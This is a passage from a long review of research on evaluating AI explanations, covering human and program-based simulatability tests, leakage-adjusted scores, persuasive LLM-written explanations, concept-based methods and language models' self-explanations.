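The bank's income explanation of its postcode model also relied on a correlation. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even if it matches the model on every real case, because the feature in the explanation may always have the same value as the one the model uses.

Before the study, the researchers told students that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but most students who saw rules without race and gender still trusted the model. Letting people ask questions may work better. Of six other students who could explore several explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it. Six people are too few to support much of a conclusion, but letting people choose their own questions is a sensible defence against explanations that leave things out.

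### Explanations written to persuade

Language models make it easy to vary how persuasive an explanation is while keeping the prediction the same. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues did this in a preregistered experiment with 320 people, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Half of the participants judged whether secondary school students would pass a course, using facts such as study time and absences. The other half judged whether people earned more than $108,000 a year, using facts such as age and occupation.

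Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The predictions were right about two thirds of the time for students and three quarters for incomes. A quarter of the participants got only the predictions. The others also got explanations, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write neutrally, persuasively, or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One explanation of the last kind described a 28-year-old manager "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The explanations appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping them. Each person made 20 decisions after some practice, rated their confidence in each one, and then found out whether they had been right.

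The researchers expected that people who read more persuasive explanations would follow the model more often, decide less accurately and have confidence that matched their accuracy less well. The results were different:

- **Accuracy:** the type of explanation made no detectable difference (p = 0.44).
- **Reliance:** people who got neutral explanations followed the model more often than people who got only the prediction (p = 0.03). The increase for persuasive explanations was borderline (p < 0.09), and the propaganda style had less effect.
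- **Calibration:** the researchers found no evidence that explanations changed how closely people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

The accuracy result is less surprising than it looks. If a model is right 70% of the time and explanations make people 5 points more likely to follow it in every case, accuracy improves by only 2 points under the formula above. Each condition had nearly 1,600 decisions, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 2 or 3 points in either direction.

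The propaganda condition is also hard to interpret, because asking for logical fallacies produces bad arguments, and people who find an explanation ridiculous aren't persuaded by it. A strong, well-written argument for a wrong answer might still mislead people more than a neutral one.

Marusich and colleagues then did an unplanned analysis of right and wrong predictions separately. People who got only the prediction followed right ones more often than wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so people became somewhat less selective. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the model when they got the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% when they got either of the more persuasive kinds, but this difference could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide after reading the propaganda.

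GPT-4o is now an old model. The researchers also generated explanations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and measures of sentiment and persuasive language varied across the three styles in a similar way. But participants in this experiment did not see those newer explanations.

*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a task without clear right answers. In the study, 124 people each labelled three short political articles as left, centre or right. They then saw a GPT model's label with an explanation, and could change their answer. Their agreement with the model rose from 61% to 72% overall. It rose from 68% to 76% on articles where the model's label matched a published rating of the outlet's politics, and from 55% to 68% on articles where it didn't.

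People changed 51 of their 372 answers. In 19 cases they switched to the outlet's rating, in 19 they switched away from it, and in 13 they replaced one label that didn't match the rating with another. Their answers therefore matched the rating no more often than before, but their confidence rose from 5.3 to 5.75 out of 7. The rise was about the same whether or not the model's label matched the rating.

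Every participant saw the label and the explanation together, so the study can't show how much of the change was due to the explanation. Longer explanations were associated with more changes. People who got three points of reasoning changed 37 of 186 answers, while those who got one sentence changed 14 of 186. The model had given different labels in the two versions for 8 of the 60 articles, but the gap in changed answers remained when Wang and colleagues excluded those articles.

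### Whether prediction is the wrong goal

If people want explanations to help them make better decisions, researchers could test those decisions directly instead of testing predictions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, argue that prediction tests give the wrong answer because they force people to study the explanations. In real work, nobody makes people read an explanation, and they avoid mental effort where they can.

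The experiment on reviews and logic questions provides some support for this. Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked. Among those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the model's reasoning. Some participants said they had used the highlights to read faster.

Buçinca and colleagues compared the two kinds of test using 24 photographs of meals. The question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 18 of the 24. Its answers were explained with either four photographs of meals it treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one case the list showed that it had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

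In the prediction experiment, 183 people learned each meal's true fat content and then predicted what the AI would decide. Each person saw photographs for half of the meals and ingredient lists for the other half. In the decision experiment, other people judged the fat content themselves. Some had no help, some got the AI's recommendation, and some got the recommendation with an explanation, seeing each type of explanation in turn.

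People trusted and preferred the AI that used similar photographs as explanations in the prediction experiment, but the one that listed ingredients in the decision experiment. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results from prediction tests may not carry over to decisions. They also found that people making decisions noticed the AI's errors better with the photographs, even though they preferred the ingredient lists.

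These results are better evidence against ratings than against prediction, because people's ratings of which explanations they trusted and preferred reversed between the two experiments. In the prediction experiment, the ratings favoured the photographs, which were better for noticing errors. That experiment also had no group that predicted without explanations, so it didn't measure a simulatability gain. Someone who always gave the true answer as their prediction would have scored 75%.

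The two tasks also require different knowledge. People who already knew the fat content only had to predict whether the AI would get it wrong. People making the decision had to work out the fat content as well, which is hard from a photograph. In Bansal and colleagues' summary of the study, people scored 46% alone and 74% with the AI, which scored 75% by itself. Even someone who could predict the AI very well might not have known enough about food to improve on its answers.

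Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found a more direct conflict between prediction and decisions in their experiments on property prices. People could simulate the clear two-feature model, but those who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes, possibly because the visible numbers distracted them from the property itself. Bansal and colleagues report that in one of these experiments, people's estimates were off by an average of $331,000 without a model's help and $232,000 with it, while the model alone was off by $200,000.

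Prediction scores are a poor substitute for testing decisions, because knowing what a model will output is different from knowing whether it is right. A loan officer who has learned that the model penalises late payments can predict that it will reject an applicant with three of them. To see that the rejection is a mistake, she needs information the model lacks, such as that the applicant was in hospital when the payments were due. An explanation of the model won't tell her that, and studying it leaves her less time to find out.

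One reply is that persuading people to follow a good model is useful even if explanations don't make them more discerning. The invented officer made 12 more correct decisions in every 100 after the explanations persuaded her. This is a fair point about people who distrust a model without good reason. But someone who only becomes more willing to agree can never do better than the model alone, so it would take less effort to let the model decide. Often a person makes the final decision because the law or ethics requires someone to take responsibility for it, and persuading that person to agree more readily defeats this purpose. Bansal and colleagues worry particularly that doctors might feel reassured by an explanation and stop checking.

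Other methods can help people use a model's advice better. Showing the model's confidence was enough for people to outperform the model in all three of Bansal and colleagues' tasks. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided best when they had to give their own answer before seeing the model's. This method works without a more persuasive explanation.

A stronger reply is that many people who need to understand a model aren't making single decisions with it. An auditor has to judge whether thousands of future decisions will be acceptable, so she needs to know what the model will do with people whose files she hasn't seen. An engineer who can predict which meals an AI will misread can collect more training photographs of them. In the pneumonia example, an explanation of the whole model was useful even if it never improved a diagnosis, because doctors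 could learn from it that the model gave asthma patients a lower risk. Bansal and colleagues themselves describe this as a success, because it made the doctors suspect that the model had learned a misleading correlation.

None of these experiments tested whether people who predict a model better also find more of its faults. Researchers could test this by planting faults in a model, giving groups of auditors explanations with different simulatability gains, and counting how many faults each group finds.

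The bail study suggests that ordinary prediction scores won't be enough. The law students were in effect auditors who had to say whether the model was fit to deploy, and an explanation that matched 98% of the model's outputs led most of those who read it to the wrong answer. An auditor who cares about racial discrimination should use a test that includes pairs of defendants who differ only in race. The misleading explanation would fail on every pair in which the model treats the two defendants differently.

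## Tests that replace the person with a program

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Mills and colleagues had 10 people work 40 hours each to cover 1,848 prompts. At that rate, testing all 18,000 questions in their ALMANACS benchmark, without explanations and with four kinds of explanation, would take almost 20,000 hours. A program can do this in a fraction of the time, and fatigue and practice don't affect its predictions. Researchers can also change one setting of an explanation method and run the whole test again.

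When a program replaces the person, the score depends on what the program can extract from an explanation, which may be very different from what a person can. A program can add up 50 small numbers that no reader would try to add. It may also have so much information about the task that the explanation adds little.

### Adjusting for leaked answers

Using a program lets researchers measure label leakage, because they can show it an explanation without the input and check whether it still predicts the output. Hase and colleagues did this to correct simulatability scores, training the language model T5 to predict another model's outputs from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. They randomly hid the input or the explanation during training so that T5 would learn all three tasks. Otherwise T5 relied too heavily on explanations and did badly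 without them, which would have made the explanations look more useful than they were.

Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability, takes three steps:

1. Sort the cases into two groups. A case counts as leaking if the simulator gets the output right from the explanation alone.
2. In each group, subtract the simulator's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with the input and explanation.
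3. Take the plain average of the two gains, however many cases each group contains.

Suppose 80 in every 100 explanations leak, and the simulator's accuracy is as follows.

| Group | Share of cases | Input alone | Input and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80% | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Not leaking | 20% | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

The raw gain weights each group by its size:

0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.214

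The adjusted gain weights the groups equally:

(0.28 − 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.115

The adjustment can reverse a comparison. On commonsense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3% of one T5 model's answers from explanations the model wrote after answering, and 90.1% of people's answers from explanations people wrote. After the adjustment, the gain was 14.7 percentage points for the people's explanations and −1.3 for the model's, which is indistinguishable from zero.

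The adjustment limits the credit for leakage but doesn't remove it. In the leaking group, a simulator with the explanation can copy the answer and a simulator without it can't, so the gain of 0.28 might involve no insight into the model. That would leave the other group's gain of −0.05 as the only clear evidence, and it suggests that the explanations give no insight. It seems better to report both gains as well as their average.

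Equal weighting also makes the adjusted gain sensitive to a few cases in the smaller group. If the simulator got 2 more of the 20 non-leaking cases right, the raw gain would rise from 0.214 to 0.234, but the adjusted gain would rise from 0.115 to 0.165.

It's also hard to say what should count as a leak. "She has three late payments" doesn't state the loan model's decision, but a simulator that has seen many of the model's decisions can infer "reject" from it. The sentence then counts as leaking, even though it is the kind of reason a reader needs. If there are only two possible outputs, a simulator that guesses from a meaningless explanation will be right half the time, so about half of meaningless explanations will count as leaking. Hase and colleagues tried grouping cases by the simulator's estimated probability instead, with up to 100 groups, and the scores typically moved by less than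 a point. This suggests that the exact cutoff doesn't matter much, but it doesn't help to distinguish a good reason from a restated answer.

Three of the researchers did T5's task themselves on 600 cases to see whether it was a reasonable substitute for a person. Their results agreed fairly well with T5's on which explanations leaked the answer (a correlation of 0.53), but much less on which explanations helped (0.29). In about 65% of the cases where an explanation changed whether T5 was right, it made no difference to whether the person was right. Online workers' ratings of the explanations didn't track the adjusted gains either. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

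Changing the program can also change the result. For the same human-written explanations about pairs of sentences, the adjusted gain was 4.3 points with T5 as the simulator and −1.1 with RoBERTa, a different language model.

### Programs that learn from explanations

Another way to deal with leakage is to take the explanations away before the test, as Hase and Bansal did with people. Danish Pruthi and colleagues proposed a version for programs, which *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) describes and criticises. The model acts as a teacher, and a student program learns to imitate it. The student sees the teacher's explanations during training but not during the test, so it can't copy answers from them. The method rates explanations by how much they improve the student's accuracy.

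Selbæk and Hammer object that this score also depends on how capable the student is. Suppose a simple student matches 70% of the loan model's decisions without explanations and 78% with them, while a more powerful student matches 88% and 89%. The same explanations raise the simple student's score by 8 points and the powerful student's by 1. Changing the student could even reverse the ranking of two explanation methods.

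Human readers also differ in ability, so a score that depends on the student program is not obviously worse than one that depends on the reader. But a researcher can choose a student that favours her own method, perhaps without noticing, so she should report results for several students.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon, proposes "SimEval" as a cheap way to decide which explanations to test on people. User studies can usually test only a few methods, and researchers often pick popular ones without much justification. In a SimEval, a researcher trains one program for each type of information that participants might see. For the loan model, one program might get applications with LIME scores, another applications with SHAP scores, and a third only the applications. Each program learns to predict the model's decisions from labelled examples,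 and the researcher then tests it on new applications.

The same approach works for questions other than forward simulation. In one task, the program had to predict whether a model's output would go up if a certain feature increased. The researchers drew the examples from many models, so that the program had to learn how to use explanations instead of memorising one model's behaviour. In another task, it had to detect errors in a model's training data, such as missing values that someone had filled in with the average.

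The researchers compared their programs' results with those from earlier experiments on people and a new one of their own. When one explanation gave the programs a significantly higher score than another, people showed a similar gap. The researchers warn that smaller differences may not appear in people, and that a program's accuracy doesn't predict people's accuracy. They recommend using SimEvals to choose what to test on people, not to replace those tests.

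A low score is more useful than a high one for this purpose. If an explanation doesn't help a program after 1,000 examples, it probably won't help a person who sees 16, unless she has relevant knowledge that the program lacks. A high score shows only that some program can use information in the explanation.

That information may give away the output without explaining how the model works, as SHAP scores do when a program adds them up. Selbæk and Hammer illustrate this with a predictor that adds up the SHAP scores of each known case and then averages these totals over similar cases. Its answers wouldn't change if someone replaced every score with an invented one but kept each case's total the same, even if the new scores attributed every loan rejection to the applicant's account age.

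### Language models as simulators

ALMANACS replaces the person with a language model, which can read explanations without special training. It covers 12 topics, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and sycophancy. Each topic has 15 scenarios with five blanks, and each blank can be filled with any of 15 phrases. GPT-4 wrote several hundred scenarios per topic, and the researchers kept those where generalising from training questions to test questions was hardest. The test questions include some phrases that don't appear in the training questions.

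GPT-4 had to predict the probability that each of two models, Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion), would answer yes to a yes-or-no question. For each test question, GPT-4 received the 10 most similar training questions with that model's probabilities, either alone or with explanations. It never received an explanation for the test question itself, so leakage couldn't help it.

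Mills and colleagues measured the errors with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model says yes with probability y and the simulator predicts ỹ, the error is:

y × log(y ÷ ỹ) + (1 − y) × log((1 − y) ÷ (1 − ỹ))

A perfect prediction scores 0. With natural logarithms, predicting 60% when the true probability is 80% scores about 0.09. The table shows average errors over all 12 topics.

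| What GPT-4 saw with each example | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a clearly different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own explanation in words | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The words that got the most attention inside the model | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The words that Integrated Gradients scored highest | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method consistently beat having no explanation. GPT-4 did learn something from the examples, since always predicting the model's average probability gave larger errors of 0.15 and 0.17.

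Most of the apparent harm from Vicuna's own explanations came from one topic, situational awareness, where they raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27. Over the other 11 topics, the average error was about 0.08 with or without them. Some explanations helped on particular topics. For example, showing a similar question with a different answer reduced the error for Flan-Alpaca from 0.19 to 0.15 on sycophancy. But with four methods, two models and 12 topics, a few improvements of this size could be due to chance.

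Attention and Integrated Gradients had both done well in Pruthi and colleagues' student-teacher test. The difference could come from the models, the tasks or the simulator, so a method that passes one automated test may well fail another.

To test whether GPT-4 can use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model being explained with a simple formula that gave each blank a weight, and wrote explanations that they knew were informative. GPT-4's error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of which blanks and phrases mattered, and 0.16 with the exact weights. So GPT-4 can apply a general description of a simple model to new questions. The methods in the main test were harder to use because they explained one answer at a time, and GPT-4 had to find the general pattern itself.

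The 10 human labellers saw the same examples as GPT-4, on questions from five of the topics. Overall, the explanations didn't clearly help them either. But on hiring decisions, people predicted better with the model's own explanations or with highlighted words, while GPT-4 did equally well with and without them. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues therefore think the benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit to people than to show a false one. GPT-4 can infer so much from 10 examples that it may learn little more from explanations that a person would need.

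### Simulators that do the task themselves

ConSim, which Antonin Poché, Alon Jacovi and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to concept-based explanations. A concept method searches for recurring patterns in a neural network's internal activity and estimates how much each one contributes to each output. It can then describe a pattern by the words that activate it most. In a model that predicts people's jobs from short biographies, for example, one pattern might respond to "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth" and make the model more likely to answer "dentist".

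In ConSim, a language model is given 20 texts with another model's outputs, with or without explanations, and predicts that model's outputs for 20 new texts. The model being explained is wrong on half of the 40 texts. ConSim ranked the concept-based explanation methods in much the same order across datasets, models and simulators. Some methods, including sparse autoencoders (networks that learn to describe each internal state with a few active patterns), led to better predictions than no explanation, while others, such as principal component analysis, led to worse ones.

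Poché and Fanny Jourdan, who helped create ConSim, were among its critics a year later. Poché and colleagues reproduced the broad ranking with new models and simulators, then checked whether the simulators were using the explanations. They tested three types of explanation (concepts, feature attributions and written reasons) on six datasets, with four simulators of up to about 15 billion parameters.

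For three of the simulators, Qwen, Gemma and Phi, concept explanations usually improved accuracy by only one to three percentage points. Attributions helped significantly only with Qwen, and written reasons didn't reliably help with any of the three. The fourth simulator, Llama, scored lower with every kind of explanation.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators were mostly doing the classification task themselves. Part of the evidence is that they could score above 70% on several datasets without any examples or explanations. There was other evidence too:

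- On film reviews, the simulators agreed with the model on only 45% to 53% of cases, but given only the task description and class names, they matched the true answer on more than 90%. They were judging the reviews instead of predicting the model.
- Adding examples or explanations changed few predictions. Any two types of prompt led to the same prediction between 77% and 90% of the time.
- For a model that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one concept method described a pattern about dentistry and teeth. Another described a pattern about scholarships and professors that counted against "dentist". The simulator's average score was 0.712 with either.
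- Telling the simulator to copy the classifier even when it disagreed generally lowered its score.

The clearest gains came on an emotion dataset where the simulators had to distinguish similar labels, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the suspicion, since explanations are more useful to a simulator when the task is hard for it.

The 70% scores are harder to explain this way, because simulators had to match many of the model's mistakes to reach them. Some labels may be doubtful, in which case the simulator and the model could both be giving a reasonable answer that the dataset counts as wrong.

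ConSim had already tried to stop simulators from doing the task themselves by replacing the class names in some prompts with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography still has to work out which label means "surgeon", so it needs the examples and explanations.

Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They invented a concept method that explains each output by naming its class, so the concept "surgeon" explains the prediction "surgeon". These explanations are useless when the class names are visible, and the method scored within 0.002 of having no explanation. But when the names were hidden, the explanations revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", and the method beat every other one. On average, it scored 0.138 higher than having no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real method.

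Deleting class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because words such as "operating theatre" could also reveal which label means "surgeon". A method that describes the model accurately will often use such words, so a high score doesn't show whether the method helped by describing the model or by revealing what the labels mean. The real methods' lead over having no explanation may well come from both.

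Poché and colleagues recommend testing mostly on the model's errors, so that a simulator can't score well just by solving the task correctly. If 80 of 100 test cases are errors, a simulator that always gives the true answer scores only 20%. They also recommend including a baseline that reveals only the class names, and using new or difficult tasks that simulators can't easily do from what they already know. Finally, they recommend using several simulators, favouring the more capable ones, reporting each one's results separately, and running enough repetitions to estimate the size of any effect, not only its significance.

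ALMANACS already follows some of this advice, since its questions have no objectively correct answers for a simulator to give. The problem partly remains because GPT-4 and Vicuna learned from similar kinds of text, so GPT-4 may predict Vicuna's answer to a moral dilemma from the answer it would give itself.

Simulators would score similarly with and without explanations if they ignored the explanations, but also if the explanations contained little they didn't already know. Poché and colleagues don't claim that simulators ignore explanations. Most of the gains from concepts were statistically significant for three of the four simulators, so those explanations had some effect. All four simulators were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so larger or reasoning models might make better use of explanations.

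### Prediction without a learner

Selbæk and Hammer avoid these problems by removing the simulator's knowledge and learning. They use only addition to turn the explanation into a predictor.

Suppose an explanation of the loan model contains one curve for each feature, showing how far each value raises or lowers the estimated risk of default. The average risk is 20%. A new applicant has three late payments (+25 points), low debt (−6) and old accounts (−1), so the predictor gives a risk of 38%. In general:

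prediction = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

Here cⱼ is the curve for feature j. The constant sets the average level, and nothing else is fitted to the model's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer compare the predictions with the model's outputs on new cases and report R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average output, and a negative value means they are worse.

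The score therefore can't come from a clever student or from prior knowledge about lending. Shuffling the values along each curve, so that the same numbers were attached to the wrong feature values, lowered SHAP's average R² from 0.80 to −0.42.

Some methods produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to a given value for everyone and averages the model's outputs. SHAP and LIME score one case at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer group cases with similar feature values and average their scores to get a curve. To check whether this extra step favours SHAP and LIME, they applied the same averaging to the model's own outputs, without using any explanation. After rescaling the curves to fit the model, this control had an R² of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for partial dependence and 0.82 for SHAP. So the averaging alone can't account for SHAP's score, though it might still help SHAP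 more than it would help another method.

Adding up curves can't capture interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose late payments and debt are independent, and these four types of applicant are equally common:

| Applicant | Model's risk | Sum of partial dependence curves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, high debt | 40% | 36% |
| Late payments, low debt | 20% | 24% |
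| No late payments, high debt | 12% | 16% |
| No late payments, low debt | 8% | 4% |

The average risk is 20%. It is 30% with late payments and 10% without them, so the late-payment curve is +10 or −10 points. The debt curve, calculated the same way, is +6 or −6 points. Each prediction is off by 4 points, so the average squared error is 16. The variance of the model's outputs is 152, so R² is 1 − 16 ÷ 152, or about 0.89.

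Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, no other set of curves can do better than partial dependence. The missing 0.11 therefore reflects behavior of the model that no explanation with one curve per feature could capture. In their simulations, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on each of five designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average.

The proof fails when features depend on each other. If applicants with high debt nearly always have late payments, partial dependence still averages over applicants with high debt and no late payments, who hardly exist. The model may give strange outputs for them because its training data contained so few, and these outputs distort the curve. On 13 real datasets, where features were related, SHAP had an average R² of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. SHAP scored higher than partial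 dependence on 12 of the 13.

Most of SHAP's lead came from the size of its curves rather than their shape. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each feature's curve to fit the model, its lead over partial dependence fell from about 0.10 to 0.02, and LIME's score rose to 0.76. They estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real data, but this seems too low, since rescaling raised the R² of partial dependence from 0.70 to 0.81 on their own real datasets. A researcher who reports only the unscaled score could therefore reject LIME because its curves are the wrong size, even though size might not matter to a reader who only wants to know which applicants are riskier.

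They also used shuffled explanations to compare their measure with others. Their measure rated the intact explanation better than the shuffled one 99.5% of the time. Infidelity, a faithfulness measure that checks whether attribution scores predict the effect of changing an input, did so only 35% of the time. Another measure, faithfulness correlation, did as well as theirs, so they don't claim that theirs is the best.

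Selbæk and Hammer accept that none of this measures human understanding. Their predictor adds up 57 curves for a spam filter as easily as two, whereas eight features were already too many for people in the property-price experiment. The method also undervalues some explanations that people would find easy to use. A loan officer could immediately apply the rule "Debt matters much more if the applicant has late payments", but it describes an interaction, which no sum of separate curves can express.

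## Tests of language models' explanations of themselves

A language model can explain its own answers when asked, without LIME, SHAP or any other outside method. Its explanations usually sound sensible, but models learn to write from text that is full of people's reasons, so a model could produce a sensible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. Mills and colleagues found that the self-explanations of two small models didn't consistently help GPT-4 predict their answers. Tests on larger models have mostly found some benefit, though its size depends a lot on the predictor and the test inputs.

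### Generality and precision

In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, someone asks GPT-4 whether it's hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 says yes, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation is sensible, but it would lead a reader to wrongly predict that GPT-4 would also say yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there.

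The paper measures two properties of an explanation. Both depend on follow-up questions for which the explanation implies an answer:

precision = correct predictions ÷ questions the reader could predict

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

"Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork", even though it is false, because it implies answers about more kinds of people and food. Suppose an explanation implies answers to six of ten follow-up questions. If the model gives the implied answer to five of those six, precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, and the other four questions don't count. Precision alone would favour an explanation that covers only a few near-copies of the original question, so the paper also reports generality.

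The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no general-knowledge questions that take several steps of reasoning. Language models wrote the follow-up questions, and online workers decided what each explanation implied. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. The second task was to choose which of two replies to a post people would prefer. There, GPT-4 replaced the workers in judging what the explanations implied, and precision was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. Writing the reasoning before the answer, as a chain of thought, made no clear difference compared with justifying the answer afterwards.

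These figures are above the 50% expected from guessing, but nobody in the study predicted without explanations. Someone who saw only the original question and answer might have done nearly as well. In the closest thing to a control, the model had to justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure can therefore detect a thoroughly wrong explanation, but this result doesn't establish that a normal explanation is better than none.

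In the same paper, people also rated how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between plausibility and precision was only about 0.02, which suggests that training models to write explanations people like may not make the models more predictable. Noise may partly explain the low correlation. Each StrategyQA explanation came with ten follow-up questions, of which fewer than 60% were usable, so a typical precision score was based on about six predictions. Scores based on so few predictions could hide a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

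### Explaining summaries and medical advice

Predictions of yes-or-no answers are easy to check, but nobody can predict the exact words of a model's summary, however good the explanation. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split explanations into small claims. If GPT-4 Turbo explains that its summary includes the key event and a quotation, a reader can expect both in its summary of another article that contains them. Precision is the share of these expected items that appear in the new output.

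The researchers compared a "skill-based" task, summarising news, with a "knowledge-based" one, answering patients' questions. Summarising only requires the model to pick out what matters in the article, while the advice to patients depends on medical facts the model learned in training. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for the summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for the medical advice. Generality was also lower for the advice, at 0.20 to 0.26 compared with about 0.5 for the summaries, partly because the researchers had asked for abstract explanations of the summaries and specific explanations of the advice.

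Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that this kind of test may suit skill-based tasks better. The gap between the news and medical results might be smaller than it looks. Nearly every news summary mentions the key event, so readers could have predicted much of the content without an explanation, and this study had no baseline either. The medical test was also harder to run. GPT-4 Turbo split the explanations correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for the summaries, and only 52 of its 90 altered patient questions contained everything the explanation relied on.

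The researchers checked whether a perfect score was possible by giving the model its earlier explanation and telling it to follow that explanation. Precision was 1.00, so they attribute the low medical scores to the model not following its explanations. But an altered patient question can contain new details that justify different advice. For example, a patient with the same sneezing and blocked nose who is also pregnant may need a different drug, even if the original explanation was accurate.

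### The choice of question and simulator

Hong and Roth added the missing baseline. Using StrategyQA again, they had simulators predict a model's answers to changed questions, first without its explanation and then with it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each wrote one set of changed questions. Hong and Roth made four more sets by editing the original questions in ways that linguists study, such as replacing "all" with "some".

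The human simulators were 28 student volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers. The table shows how often they were right, based on 100 predictions for each kind of question.

| Source of the changed question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% |
| Added "if" clause that reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
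| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Made a word like "all" or "often" stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of 2 points is about 15 extra correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance or to practice, since the explanations always came second. The explanations therefore did little or nothing to improve people's predictions of GPT-4, but they raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

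Some of the volunteers' written reasons suggest how an explanation can mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question.

Language models appeared to benefit far more than people. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for the weaker simulator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But people always had to guess, while these simulators could decline, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. For GPT-4's chains of thought and the questions that GPT-4 wrote, the weaker simulator's score rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, mostly because it answered 91.4% of the time instead of 56.6%. When it answered, its accuracy rose only from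 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, its score would have risen from about 69% to 85%, which halves the gain.

On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, not much more often than two random guessers would agree. Its gains therefore seem an unreliable estimate of how much people would benefit.

Hong and Roth also found that explanations made simulators less likely to repeat the model's original answer, especially when that answer was wrong. They count this as a correction, but it isn't always one. The simulator's task is to predict the model, and a model that got the first question wrong may make the same mistake on the second.

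### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test with models that were current in early 2026. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions and asked a model a question about each one, such as whether a man in his forties with normal cholesterol and chest pain had heart disease. The other six datasets covered diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employees leaving their jobs, and self-driving cars that must choose whom to hit. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of similar inputs. Five of the seven use records of real people; the employee data are synthetic, and the researchers generated the driving dilemmas themselves.

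Five language models then predicted the answer for the second input in each pair, with and without the explanation of the first answer. The main measure was the normalised simulatability gain, the share of baseline errors (those made without the explanation) that the explanation removes. The table shows six of the 18 models, and its last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

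| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Very small models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size, larger models didn't reliably do better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that anyone can download, scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5. More reasoning before the answer made little difference.

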